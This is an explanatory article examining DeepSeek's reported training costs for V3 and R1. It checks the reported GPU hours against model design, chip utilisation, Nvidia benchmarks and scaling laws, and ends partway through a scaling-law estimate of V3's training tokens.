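# The DeepSeek-V3 and R1 training cost dispute and what outsiders could verify

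## What did DeepSeek say its models cost to train?

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, released a large language model called V3. The company reported that training had taken 2.788 million hours of processor time, worth $5.576 million at an assumed rental price. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 for mathematics, programming and other tasks that require step-by-step reasoning. R1 scored about as well as the best reasoning model that the American company OpenAI then offered to developers, and people in industry and government began to argue over whether a Chinese company could have trained it for less than $6 million. Fortune (2025) reported that markets reacted within days, with shares of Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips involved, falling 17%, or roughly $600 billion in market value.

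DeepSeek reported $5.576 million as only part of the cost of developing V3. It did not give that figure as the cost of R1.

### How a company trains a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to make each prediction. Text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the size of a training dataset is measured in tokens.

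Training starts from random weights. During pre-training, the computer compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens in a very large body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This stage usually takes most of the processor time and produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not very good at answering questions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on chosen examples of questions with good answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a question, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes R1's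 scoring in its simplest form, a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes 256 such experts, of which 8 are active for any one token, plus one more that every token passes through. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, about one in eighteen, are active for each token. All the parameters take up memory, but only the active ones add to the arithmetic for each token, so estimating V3's training cost from its total size gives a far higher figure than the design implies.

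DeepSeek stated its costs in GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. A GPU hour is one graphics processor (GPU) running for one hour. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The number of FLOP performed in a GPU hour depends on the chip and on its utilisation, which is the useful arithmetic it performs as a share of its theoretical peak.

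### What DeepSeek released, and when

DeepSeek released V3's weights without documentation and published the technical report a day later, according to *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a short blog note by the software developer Simon Willison. DeepSeek's release notice of 26 December 2024 listed 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2024). The technical report gave the GPU hours and the training cost in dollars.

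DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. The announcement listed a price for using R1, $2.19 per million output tokens, but no training cost. Customer prices are a poor guide to training costs. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, the model DeepSeek compared R1 with, and Epoch AI attributed the gap mostly to OpenAI's profit margins rather than to DeepSeek's model being more efficient.

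For eight months, DeepSeek had given an official training cost for V3 but not for R1. On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with a short passage and a table on training cost in its supplementary information. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CTV News as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, that this was DeepSeek's first estimate for R1 and had not been in the January version of the paper.

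Both models are "open weight", meaning anyone may download their trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Willison remarked on the first day that the V3 report described the 14.8 trillion tokens as high-quality and diverse but did not otherwise document them.

### V3's 2.788 million GPU hours

The V3 technical report breaks the total into three stages.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
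|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives the pre-training total of 2,664,000 GPU hours, which would have taken the cluster about 54 days.

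Context extension is further training on longer passages so that the model can handle long documents as input. Post-training, at 5,000 GPU hours, accounts for less than 0.2% of the total. The whole cluster could have supplied those hours in about two and a half hours. Pre-training accounts for nearly 96%, so any dispute about whether V3's reported total is true is in practice a dispute about pre-training.

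Willison called the training cost "by far the most interesting detail" in the report. He compared V3's 2.788 million GPU hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many, on a dataset of about the same size. Part of the gap comes from the models' designs. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B is not and uses all 405 billion, also about 11 times as many. The match between the two ratios is partly luck, because the companies used different chips and number formats, but it shows that a gap of this size requires no unusual explanation.

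Directly after the total, DeepSeek stated that the figures cover only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments" on the model's design, algorithms and data. An ablation experiment trains a version of a model, often a small one, with a single feature removed or changed to find out what that feature contributes. A company may run a great many of these before it settles on a design. The table also leaves out the costs of DeepSeek's earlier models, staff salaries and collecting the training text.

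The reported total covers only the final training run that produced the released model. It excludes the cost of the experiments, failed runs and models that preceded it. DeepSeek said so in its report, but people repeated the total more widely than this caveat.

### Where the dollars come from

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by counting the GPU hours used in training and multiplying them by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800. It ran the training on a cluster that it called its own and, as far as its report shows, did not pay that sum to anyone. *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, accordingly wrote of "hypothetical rental costs".

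The estimated cost is proportional to the assumed price of a GPU hour. The same 2.788 million GPU hours would come to about $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and about $8.4 million at $3 an hour. The four digits of "$5.576 million" come entirely from the count of hours, since the assumed price of $2 has only one digit, so they don't reflect a careful accounting of expenses.

Converting GPU hours to dollars at a rental price allows a comparison between a company that owns its chips and one that rents them, because the hourly rate covers the chip purchase, electricity, building and owner's profit. Epoch AI used the same $2 rate in its own calculation and estimated that pre-training cost about $5.3 million. The result is an estimate of what the computing would cost to rent, so it is misleading to compare it with another company's total budget and conclude that DeepSeek did for $6 million what others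 did for billions. The useful figure for testing DeepSeek's claim is the 2.788 million GPU hours, because it describes computing that was done rather than a hypothetical rental bill.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek started R1 from V3-Base, the base model produced by V3's pre-training. Epoch AI wrote, "The pre-training run for DeepSeek r1 was DeepSeek v3." DeepSeek then post-trained the model, mostly by reinforcement learning.

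The work went through two models. A revised version of the R1 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the team first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. In each of 10,400 training steps the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which adds up to some 5.3 million answers. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself the team went back to V3-Base and proceeded in stages:

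- fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, some of them cleaned-up outputs of R1-Zero;
- a round of reinforcement learning;
- fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were reasoning problems;
- a last round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek reported the cost of training R1 in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800s for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same chips for R1. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU hours.

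| Part of R1's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creation of fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The dollar figures again assume a price of $2 per GPU hour. At $1.50 to $3, the total would be about $220,000 to $440,000. The hours are consistent with one another, since 512 chips running for 198 hours make 101,376 GPU hours, and 512 chips running for 80 hours make 40,960. Guo and colleagues make a small slip in the text when they equate "about 4 days" with roughly 80 hours, which is closer to three days. The table matches the 80 hours.

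Some of the coverage got the inputs wrong. The supplement gives the chip count as "64*8", or 512, presumably 64 servers with eight GPUs each. HyperAI's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train* dropped the multiplication sign and reported 648 GPUs. With that many, the two training runs and the data would take about 185,000 GPU hours, which does not match DeepSeek's own total. The Reuters story in CTV News had the right number of chips but included only the 80 hours for R1, not the 198 hours for R1-Zero. Eighty hours on 512 chips cost $82,000 at DeepSeek's price, little more than a quarter of the $294,000 in the headline.

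Like the V3 table, R1's table gives the cost of the training that led to a released model. It does not include the hours the team spent preparing for the main runs with experiments on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, which used an older Nvidia chip, the A100. It also has no line for the unsuccessful attempts described in a section of the same supplement.

### Why neither figure is the cost of R1

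In January 2025, V3 was the only model with a published training cost, but R1 was more famous, and writers attributed V3's cost to R1. Scott Nover wrote in *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* (GZERO Media) that DeepSeek claimed to have needed only $6 million in computing power to develop R1, but that figure was for V3. In September, headlines made the opposite error, giving $294,000 as the cost of R1 without counting the cost of V3.

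Some outlets explained that the $294,000 figure for R1 excludes the cost of the V3 base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that the base model cost much more. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news report, put the base model's cost at about $6 million, but the line under its headline said the company "made the market-shaking LLM for $300,000".

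Adding the two tables gives 2.935 million GPU hours, or about $5.87 million at $2 an hour. R1 started from V3's base model, so a strict count would leave out V3's own post-training, but that removes only $10,000. Reinforcement learning and the data for it make up about 5% of the total. The January mistake was therefore small in dollars, although nobody outside DeepSeek could have been certain of that at the time. The September mistake left out 95% of the GPU hours in R1's final training.

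Even when the two models' costs are added together, the cost of R1 depends on which shared work is counted, because work on each model contributed to the other. In the V3 report, DeepSeek wrote that during V3's post-training it had distilled reasoning ability "from the DeepSeek-R1 series of models", which means that it trained V3 on the outputs of an early reasoning model of its own. V3's cost table has no line for training that earlier model. The R1 team, in turn, reused part of V3's fine-tuning data and used the finished V3 to judge some of the answers that went into R1's fine-tuning data.

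### Four quantities under one number

The public dispute often treated $6 million as the answer to four different questions.

In its tables, DeepSeek reports only the compute of the final run, which it puts at 2.788 million GPU hours for V3 and 147,000 more for R1. Someone who doubts these numbers is claiming that the released models took more arithmetic, or more chip time, than DeepSeek reported.

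Research compute is all the compute that a company spends on developing models, including the final run. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs supplies about 17.9 million GPU hours in a year, and V3's final run would use less than a sixth of that. DeepSeek excluded the rest of its research from the V3 figure and gave no separate figure for it, so evidence that the company spent heavily on experiments does not contradict its table.

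*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, objected that the $6 million covers only the GPU cost of the pre-training run. It omits research and the cost of owning the hardware, on which *DeepSeek Debates* estimated the company had spent well over $500 million in its history. That estimate and DeepSeek's $5.576 million can both be right, because the larger figure covers hardware that can be used to train many models, while the smaller one counts only $2 for each hour a chip worked on V3.

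The value taken from other companies' models is the hardest of the four to quantify because it has no natural unit. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, and it can spare a company much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. If DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, then V3 or R1 also benefited from some of OpenAI's spending, which even an accurate count of DeepSeek's own GPU hours would not include.

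## Do the reported GPU hours fit the model that was released?

Outsiders could test the reported GPU hours against V3's design without having observed the training run. A model's design determines how much arithmetic each training token requires. Multiplying that by the number of tokens gives the total arithmetic, and dividing by the GPU hours gives the average speed each chip must have reached. If no H800 could reach that speed, or no other engineers had come near it, at least one of DeepSeek's figures would have to be false.

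Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. For the 14.8 trillion tokens and the GPU hours, outsiders had only DeepSeek's word.

### Counting the parameters

DeepSeek published a configuration file along with the weights, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same dimensions. V3 passes each token through a stack of 61 layers. The first three are ordinary and the other 58 contain experts. Each expert consists of three matrices (grids of weights), and each matrix measures 2,048 by 7,168. With 256 experts to choose from in each of the 58 layers, the total is:

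58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653.9 billion parameters

Epoch AI did this calculation in January 2025 to confirm the model's size. The remaining 17 billion or so of V3's 671 billion parameters are in the attention part of each layer (which relates a token to the ones before it), the three ordinary layers, the one expert per layer that every token passes through, and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

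The active count follows from the same figures. The model sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts, or one in 32, which comes to 20.4 billion parameters across the 58 layers. Each token also uses nearly all of the other 17.1 billion parameters, and counting all of them gives a total of 37.5 billion. The main exception is the input table, which holds about 0.9 billion parameters, because the model looks up only one row of it per token. Without the table, the total is 36.6 billion. DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion lies between the two totals.

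Some sources, including an Nvidia technical report, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), give V3 a total of 685 billion parameters. The larger count includes a module that DeepSeek trained to predict the token after next. The model can run without it, but training it took some additional computation.

### From parameters to arithmetic

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple rule:

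training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per active weight per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each active weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards from the prediction error takes four more, a multiplication and an addition to carry the error back to the previous layer and another of each to calculate how the weight should change.

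Nvidia's engineers state the rule with active parameters so that it also holds for a mixture of experts. For V3's pre-training it gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would make the estimated computation 18 times as large. To finish in DeepSeek's reported GPU hours, each chip would then have to perform about 6,200 trillion operations a second. That is roughly three times an H800's theoretical maximum, so DeepSeek's claim would look physically impossible.

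The rule gives a slight underestimate because it counts only the multiplications that involve weights. The attention part of each layer also compares every token with earlier tokens in the passage, which takes more computation per token when passages are longer. DeepSeek trained V3 on passages of 4,096 tokens. At that length, the model dimensions in its report imply about 31 billion operations per token for the comparisons, on top of about 220 billion for the weights.

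The resulting total of 250 billion operations per token matches the approximate figure for training V3 that DeepSeek's engineers later published in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the hardware behind the model. Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of training benchmarks, lists the operations and tokens that each chip processes per second. Dividing operations by tokens also gives 250 billion operations per token for V3 without the extra prediction module, and 260 billion with it.

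On this fuller count, pre-training took between 3.7 and 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13% to 17% more than the simple rule gives. The rule fits Meta's Llama 3.1 405B much better. It gives 2,430 billion operations per token (six times 405 billion), and Zhao and colleagues calculated 2,448 billion. The gap is larger for V3 because its attention design needs a lot of arithmetic relative to the number of weights in use.

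### How fast each chip had to work

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, or 9.59 billion GPU seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the GPU seconds gives about 343 trillion operations per second per GPU.

The chip's theoretical peak depends on the number format and the version of the chip. An H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek did most of V3's training in 8 bits. Nvidia sells the H800 as a PCIe card, which fits a standard server slot, and as a faster SXM module, which is mounted on a board that connects eight chips through Nvidia's NVLink.

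| Assumed peak of the H800 | Trillion operations a second | Utilisation at 343 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe card, 8-bit | 1,500 | 23% |
| SXM module, 8-bit | about 1,980 | 17% |
| SXM module, 16-bit | about 990 | 35% |

Epoch AI assumed the PCIe card and estimated 23% utilisation. The SXM version is the better assumption, since DeepSeek described servers of eight GPUs joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, and Zhao and colleagues later stated that the H800s were SXM modules. (A later section covers whether DeepSeek really used H800s.) Assuming SXM makes the reported hours easier to believe, because each chip would have had to reach a smaller share of its peak performance.

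DeepSeek kept attention and the output table at higher precision, so roughly a seventh of the arithmetic ran at the slower 16-bit rate. Weighting the two SXM peaks accordingly gives a practical ceiling of about 1,730 trillion operations a second per chip. If the comparisons in attention count as useful arithmetic, V3's run reached about 386 trillion per chip, or 22% of that ceiling. The utilisation figures quoted for V3 usually differ because people divide the same run's throughput by different peaks.

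All of these figures are well within what the chip can do. Epoch AI wrote that the real mystery was why the run had been "so expensive", given how little of the chips' capacity it used.

### Why most of the capacity goes unused

No large training run gets near the theoretical peak. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports results from Nvidia's own H100 cluster. Llama 3 70B reached 35.5% of the 8-bit peak on about 2,000 chips, and Llama 3 405B reached about 43% on clusters of 576 to 2,304 chips. Both models are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. V3 reached about half as much, at 17% by the simple rule or just under 20% with attention included.

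The main reason is that a mixture of experts has to move a great deal of data between chips. V3 is far too large for one GPU, so DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, four to a GPU. Each token, by then a list of 7,168 numbers, has to go to the GPUs that hold its eight experts, and the results have to come back. This happens in all 58 layers.

Epoch AI estimated the outward traffic by assuming two bytes for each number:

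2 bytes × 8 experts × 7,168 × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

InfiniBand, the network between the servers, carries about 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU. At that rate, 2,048 GPUs would need 11 days and 7 hours to send the tokens out. Returning the results takes more time, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. Epoch AI concluded that the communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek had done nothing about it.

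DeepSeek's report describes several remedies. The first limits each token to experts in no more than four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, then continues over NVLink, which is about three times as fast. DeepSeek also compressed the outgoing numbers from 16 bits to 8. Together these two measures would cut Epoch AI's estimate for the outward trip from 11 days to less than three.

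The engineers then wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that overlaps much of the remaining communication with computation. It interleaves two streams of work, so that a chip can compute on one batch of tokens while another is in transit. By their account, communication would otherwise have taken about as long as computation. But the method reduced each H800's arithmetic capacity by 15%, because DeepSeek set aside 20 of the chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.

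Other losses come from idle GPUs and small experts. DeepSeek divided the layers among 16 groups of GPUs, which work like stations on an assembly line, so some groups are idle at the beginning and end of each training step. Zhao and colleagues measured this idle time at 2.06 seconds in a step of 19.93 seconds. Small experts also mean small matrices, which GPUs process less efficiently than large ones. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than half for V3. Even after they had optimised the sorting of tokens by expert, it added about 9% to the running time of a layer.

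The same pattern appears when one company trains both kinds of model. Nvidia got these results on H100s with its September 2025 software release. The percentages are calculated from the 8-bit peak.

| Model | Design | H100s | Trillion operations a second per GPU | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 1,024 | 763 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | Dense | 64 | 727 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 1,024 | 338 | 17% |
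| Qwen3 235B | Mixture of experts | 256 | 178 | 9% |

Nvidia later raised the result for Qwen3, a Chinese model from Alibaba, to 242 trillion. That is still only 12% of the peak.

### What other engineers measured on the same model

Nvidia's benchmarks allow a more direct comparison, because its engineers ran V3's published design on the H100, which differs from the H800 mainly in its faster links between GPUs. Tokens per second is the best unit for comparing them, since it doesn't depend on how anyone counts operations or defines a GPU's peak speed. DeepSeek's figures imply 1,543 tokens per second for each GPU.

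| Source of the speed | Chips | Tokens a second per GPU | GPU hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 1,543 | 2.66 million |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | 1,024 H100 | 1,297 | 3.17 million |
| Nvidia, March 2026 | 1,024 H100 | 1,412 | 2.91 million |

DeepSeek's reported speed is 19% higher than Nvidia's first result and 9% higher than its second. A sceptic could fairly find this odd, because Nvidia designs the chips, its engineers had more than a year longer to work on the problem, and the chips they used had better links.

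Several differences between the two setups could reasonably explain the gap. DeepSeek wrote its software for one model on one cluster, while Nvidia's has to handle many models. DeepSeek processed 15,360 passages in each step for most of the run and Nvidia 8,192, and larger steps reduce the share of time that chips spend waiting at the start and end of each one. Nvidia's engineers also split the attention part of each layer across two chips, which requires extra communication. DeepSeek had worked to avoid this kind of split. Nvidia's engineers said their settings were the best they had found, but not necessarily the best possible. Their speed on this benchmark rose by 9% in the six months between the two results.

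Nvidia's benchmark had two advantages. Its engineers forced the software to share tokens equally among the experts, whereas in a real run some experts receive more than others and the rest have to wait. They also used DeepEP, the communication code DeepSeek had released for moving tokens between experts. The measurement therefore relies partly on DeepSeek's engineering, though not on its reporting. This matters little for the question of cost, because the code is public and ran at these speeds on someone else's machines.

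If DeepSeek had exaggerated how fast its chips ran, and they were really no faster than Nvidia's, pre-training would have taken 2.9 to 3.2 million GPU hours, or $5.8 million to $6.3 million at $2 an hour. An error of that size would hardly have changed the public argument.

Some reported results are slower. In a joint project with the cloud company Nebius, PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* reported 651 tokens a second for V3 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, rising to 918 after two improvements, including DeepEP. Nvidia reached about 2,790 on the same type of chip with its own software. Nvidia has also reported that software changes alone made V3's training about six times as fast in one programming framework and nearly ten times as fast in another. So when a team fails to match DeepSeek's speed, the most likely cause is software that hasn't yet been tuned for this kind of model.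 A fast result is much stronger evidence than a slow one, because it proves that the speed is possible.

More such results should follow. According to Nvidia, the industry consortium MLCommons added V3's pre-training to MLPerf Training 6.0, a set of standard tests in which hardware companies compete on speed.

SemiAnalysis had disputed $6 million as a measure of V3's full cost, but by August 2025 it was using a similar figure for the training run itself without objection. Patel and Nishball compared the $29.1 million they calculated for pre-training Llama 3 405B with "only $5M per training run" for DeepSeek.

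### DeepSeek's own later figures

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues published more detailed measurements of V3's training in a comparison of two ways to wire the cluster's network. With the wiring DeepSeek used for V3, 2,048 GPUs processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. Each GPU performed 385 trillion operations a second, or 38.9% of the 16-bit peak according to the paper.

At 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU hours, which is within about 0.1% of what DeepSeek had reported five months before. The step time is also consistent with this daily rate. In December DeepSeek had given a step as 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens each, or 63 million tokens, and at 19.93 seconds a step that comes to 272.8 billion tokens a day.

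The paper comes from the same company as the December report, so it cannot confirm the report independently. Someone inventing the numbers could easily have made them match. But the paper did give specialists in computer hardware details such as the idle time and the length of each stage of a training step, and they would be well placed to notice an implausible figure.

The close match also suggests that DeepSeek probably calculated its total from the cluster's normal running speed instead of reading it from a log. The pre-training total is exactly the reported rate per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8. That rate is the cluster's speed when everything works, so the total leaves no allowance for lost time. Zhao and colleagues warn that crashed servers and faulty GPUs often force costly restarts in long training jobs. DeepSeek reported that V3's training was stable and that it never had to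 return to an earlier version of the model, but 2,048 GPUs are unlikely to have run for 54 days without a single hardware fault. If DeepSeek did calculate the total this way, the cluster was occupied for somewhat longer than the table implies, perhaps by a few per cent.

### Checking the long-document stage

DeepSeek's cost table lists 119,000 GPU hours for context extension, which at first looks too high. DeepSeek trained for 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on passages of 128,000, about 126 billion tokens in total. At the speed of pre-training, this would have taken about 23,000 GPU hours, a fifth of the reported figure.

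The difference comes from attention, which compares each token with the earlier tokens in its passage. Longer passages require more comparisons, which take about 31 billion operations per token in pre-training, about 250 billion at the first of the new lengths and 980 billion at the second. The two stages together require about 10²³ FLOP. Over 119,000 GPU hours, this is 245 trillion operations per second per chip, or a quarter of the 16-bit peak.

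That is slower than pre-training, as expected, because attention accounts for about three quarters of the arithmetic at these lengths and DeepSeek did not run it in 8 bits. Nvidia's engineers lost less speed when they tested V3 on passages of 256,000 tokens, keeping 88% of the utilisation they had on short ones. DeepSeek's figure is therefore a little high for the work involved, whereas a company trying to make its training look cheap would be expected to report a low one.

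### The House committee's letter

In January 2026, a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed to offer confirmation from Nvidia's records, which the calculations could not provide. John Moolenaar wrote it as chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which deals with US competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He described records the committee had obtained from Nvidia about its dealings with DeepSeek, and used them to argue for strict limits on chip exports to China.

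Moolenaar wrote that, according to these records, Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He added that Nvidia had boasted in its internal reporting that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

Both phrases appear word for word in DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the one about GPU hours in the abstract and the one about co-design in the introduction, just before the breakdown of training costs. The simplest explanation is that someone at Nvidia copied them from the published report into an internal document. Moolenaar's letter quotes no cluster log, no measurement by Nvidia's engineers and no date that would place the figure before DeepSeek published it, so it adds no independent evidence for DeepSeek's claim of 2.788 million GPU hours.

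If Nvidia's engineers worked with DeepSeek as closely as the committee describes, they may have seen how fast V3's training ran, and Nvidia may hold records that could settle the question. The committee did not publish any such records. Its members also had little reason to challenge the reported GPU hours, since they were complaining that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek do so much with so few.

### What kind of false claim the check would expose

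The calculation sets a firm lower limit of about 520,000 GPU hours for V3's pre-training, which assumes that H800s run at their full 8-bit peak without pause. At 43% of the peak, the rate Patel and Nishball reported for Llama 3 405B, pre-training would take 1.2 million hours. Engineers would have had good grounds to reject as false any figure below 1.2 million, but DeepSeek reported more than twice that many hours.

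Some people doubted the reported GPU hours in January 2025 because V3 did better on tests than Llama 3 70B, which Meta had trained with around twice the compute. Epoch AI attributed the difference to design improvements that Llama 3 lacked and thought better training data might also have contributed. This explanation is plausible, but calculations based on chip speed cannot confirm it, because a chip takes just as long to process a token whether or not the model learns much from it.

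The check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another and imply a speed that other engineers have nearly matched. It cannot show that the numbers are true. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens in 5.3 million GPU hours and then halved both figures in its report, every speed and utilisation in this section would be the same. The reported cost is therefore only as reliable as the reported number of tokens, which, unlike the number of parameters, nobody can determine from the weights.

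## Could the real run have been larger than reported?

If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have taken twice the computation, about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The published files would still be the same size, because training changes the values of the weights, not their number.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the size of the training corpus as 14.8 trillion tokens and separately describes a learning-rate schedule that adds up to the same total, or one pass through the corpus. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. After a brief warm-up, DeepSeek kept the rate at its highest level until 10 trillion tokens, lowered it over the next 4.3 trillion and held it low for the last 500 billion. A company hiding a longer run would have had to falsify this schedule as well, but that would not have been difficult.

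### Was V3 too good for its compute?

Doubling V3's training tokens to about 30 trillion would make its compute roughly equal to Llama 3 70B's, which is the arithmetic behind the sceptics' comparison.

The comparison with the larger Llama 3.1 405B is harder for the sceptics to explain. Meta used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, over the 30.84 million GPU hours that Willison cited. That is 11 times V3's reported compute, yet V3 beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests. To match Meta's compute, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 164 trillion tokens, which would have taken its 2,048 chips some 20 months. Even if DeepSeek hid a run two or three times the reported size, V3 would still have got far more out of its compute than Llama did. If better methods and data can explain most of that gap, it is hard to argue that they couldn't explain all of it.

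Epoch AI attributed the low cost to better methods and found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting it. But its calculation assumed that the reported token count was valid, because it considered 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of this scale.

DeepSeek's own test results give some idea of where V3's advantage came from. The company tested both base models with the same software, and anyone can repeat the tests because both models are public.

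| Test of the base models | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 72.5 | 90.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Factual questions in English (NaturalQuestions) | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| Text prediction (Pile, bits per byte) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

The last row measures how well each model predicts the text in the Pile, a public collection of documents. It gives the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

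V3 is far ahead in Chinese, mathematics and programming, and slightly behind on English facts and plain text prediction. DeepSeek wrote that it had increased the share of mathematics and programming in its training data, and that most of the corpus was in English and Chinese. The pattern fits a difference in the two models' training data better than a difference in training length, because longer training on the same text should help more or less everywhere. DeepSeek could have both changed the mix and trained for longer, though, so the pattern doesn't rule out a larger run.

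Different tests rank the same models in different orders. In the same set of results, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B predicts the Pile's text worse than DeepSeek's earlier model V2 does (0.638 bits per byte against 0.606), but scores 11 points higher on MATH. Someone inferring training length from the Pile result would therefore get a different answer from someone using the MATH score.

Good data can also replace much of the training a model would otherwise need. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included distillation, and Epoch AI treated the sixfold saving as an upper bound on the efficiency gain. If data and methods can save anywhere near that much training, outsiders cannot tell from a good score whether a run was twice as large as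 reported.

### Turning a loss into a number of tokens

Scaling laws offer a more quantitative test. These formulas, fitted to past training runs, relate a model's loss (the size of its prediction errors) to its number of parameters and training tokens. Outsiders can count V3's parameters and measure its loss, so in principle they could calculate how many tokens it was trained on.

DeepSeek's report contains enough data to attempt a rough answer. It lists losses on the Pile for V3 and for some smaller mixture-of-experts models that DeepSeek trained to test design choices.

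| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test model | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.727 |
| Large test model, shorter run | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 0.658 |
| Large test model, longer run | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | to be estimated | 0.548 |

The simplest scaling law assumes that the loss falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of tokens doubles, and by another fixed percentage each time the number of active parameters doubles. The estimate then takes three steps.

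1. The longer run of the large test model had 7% more tokens than the shorter one and a loss 0.3% lower. At that rate, doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 3.1%.
2. The small test model read more text than the large one. On only 578 billion tokens, its loss would have been about 0.755. The large model, with 8.7 times as many active parameters, reached 0.656, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 4.4%.
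3. Enlarging the large test model to V3's 37 billion active parameters would bring its loss down to 0.632. Getting from there to 0.548 takes another 4.6 doublings of the tokens, from 578 billion to about 14 trillion.

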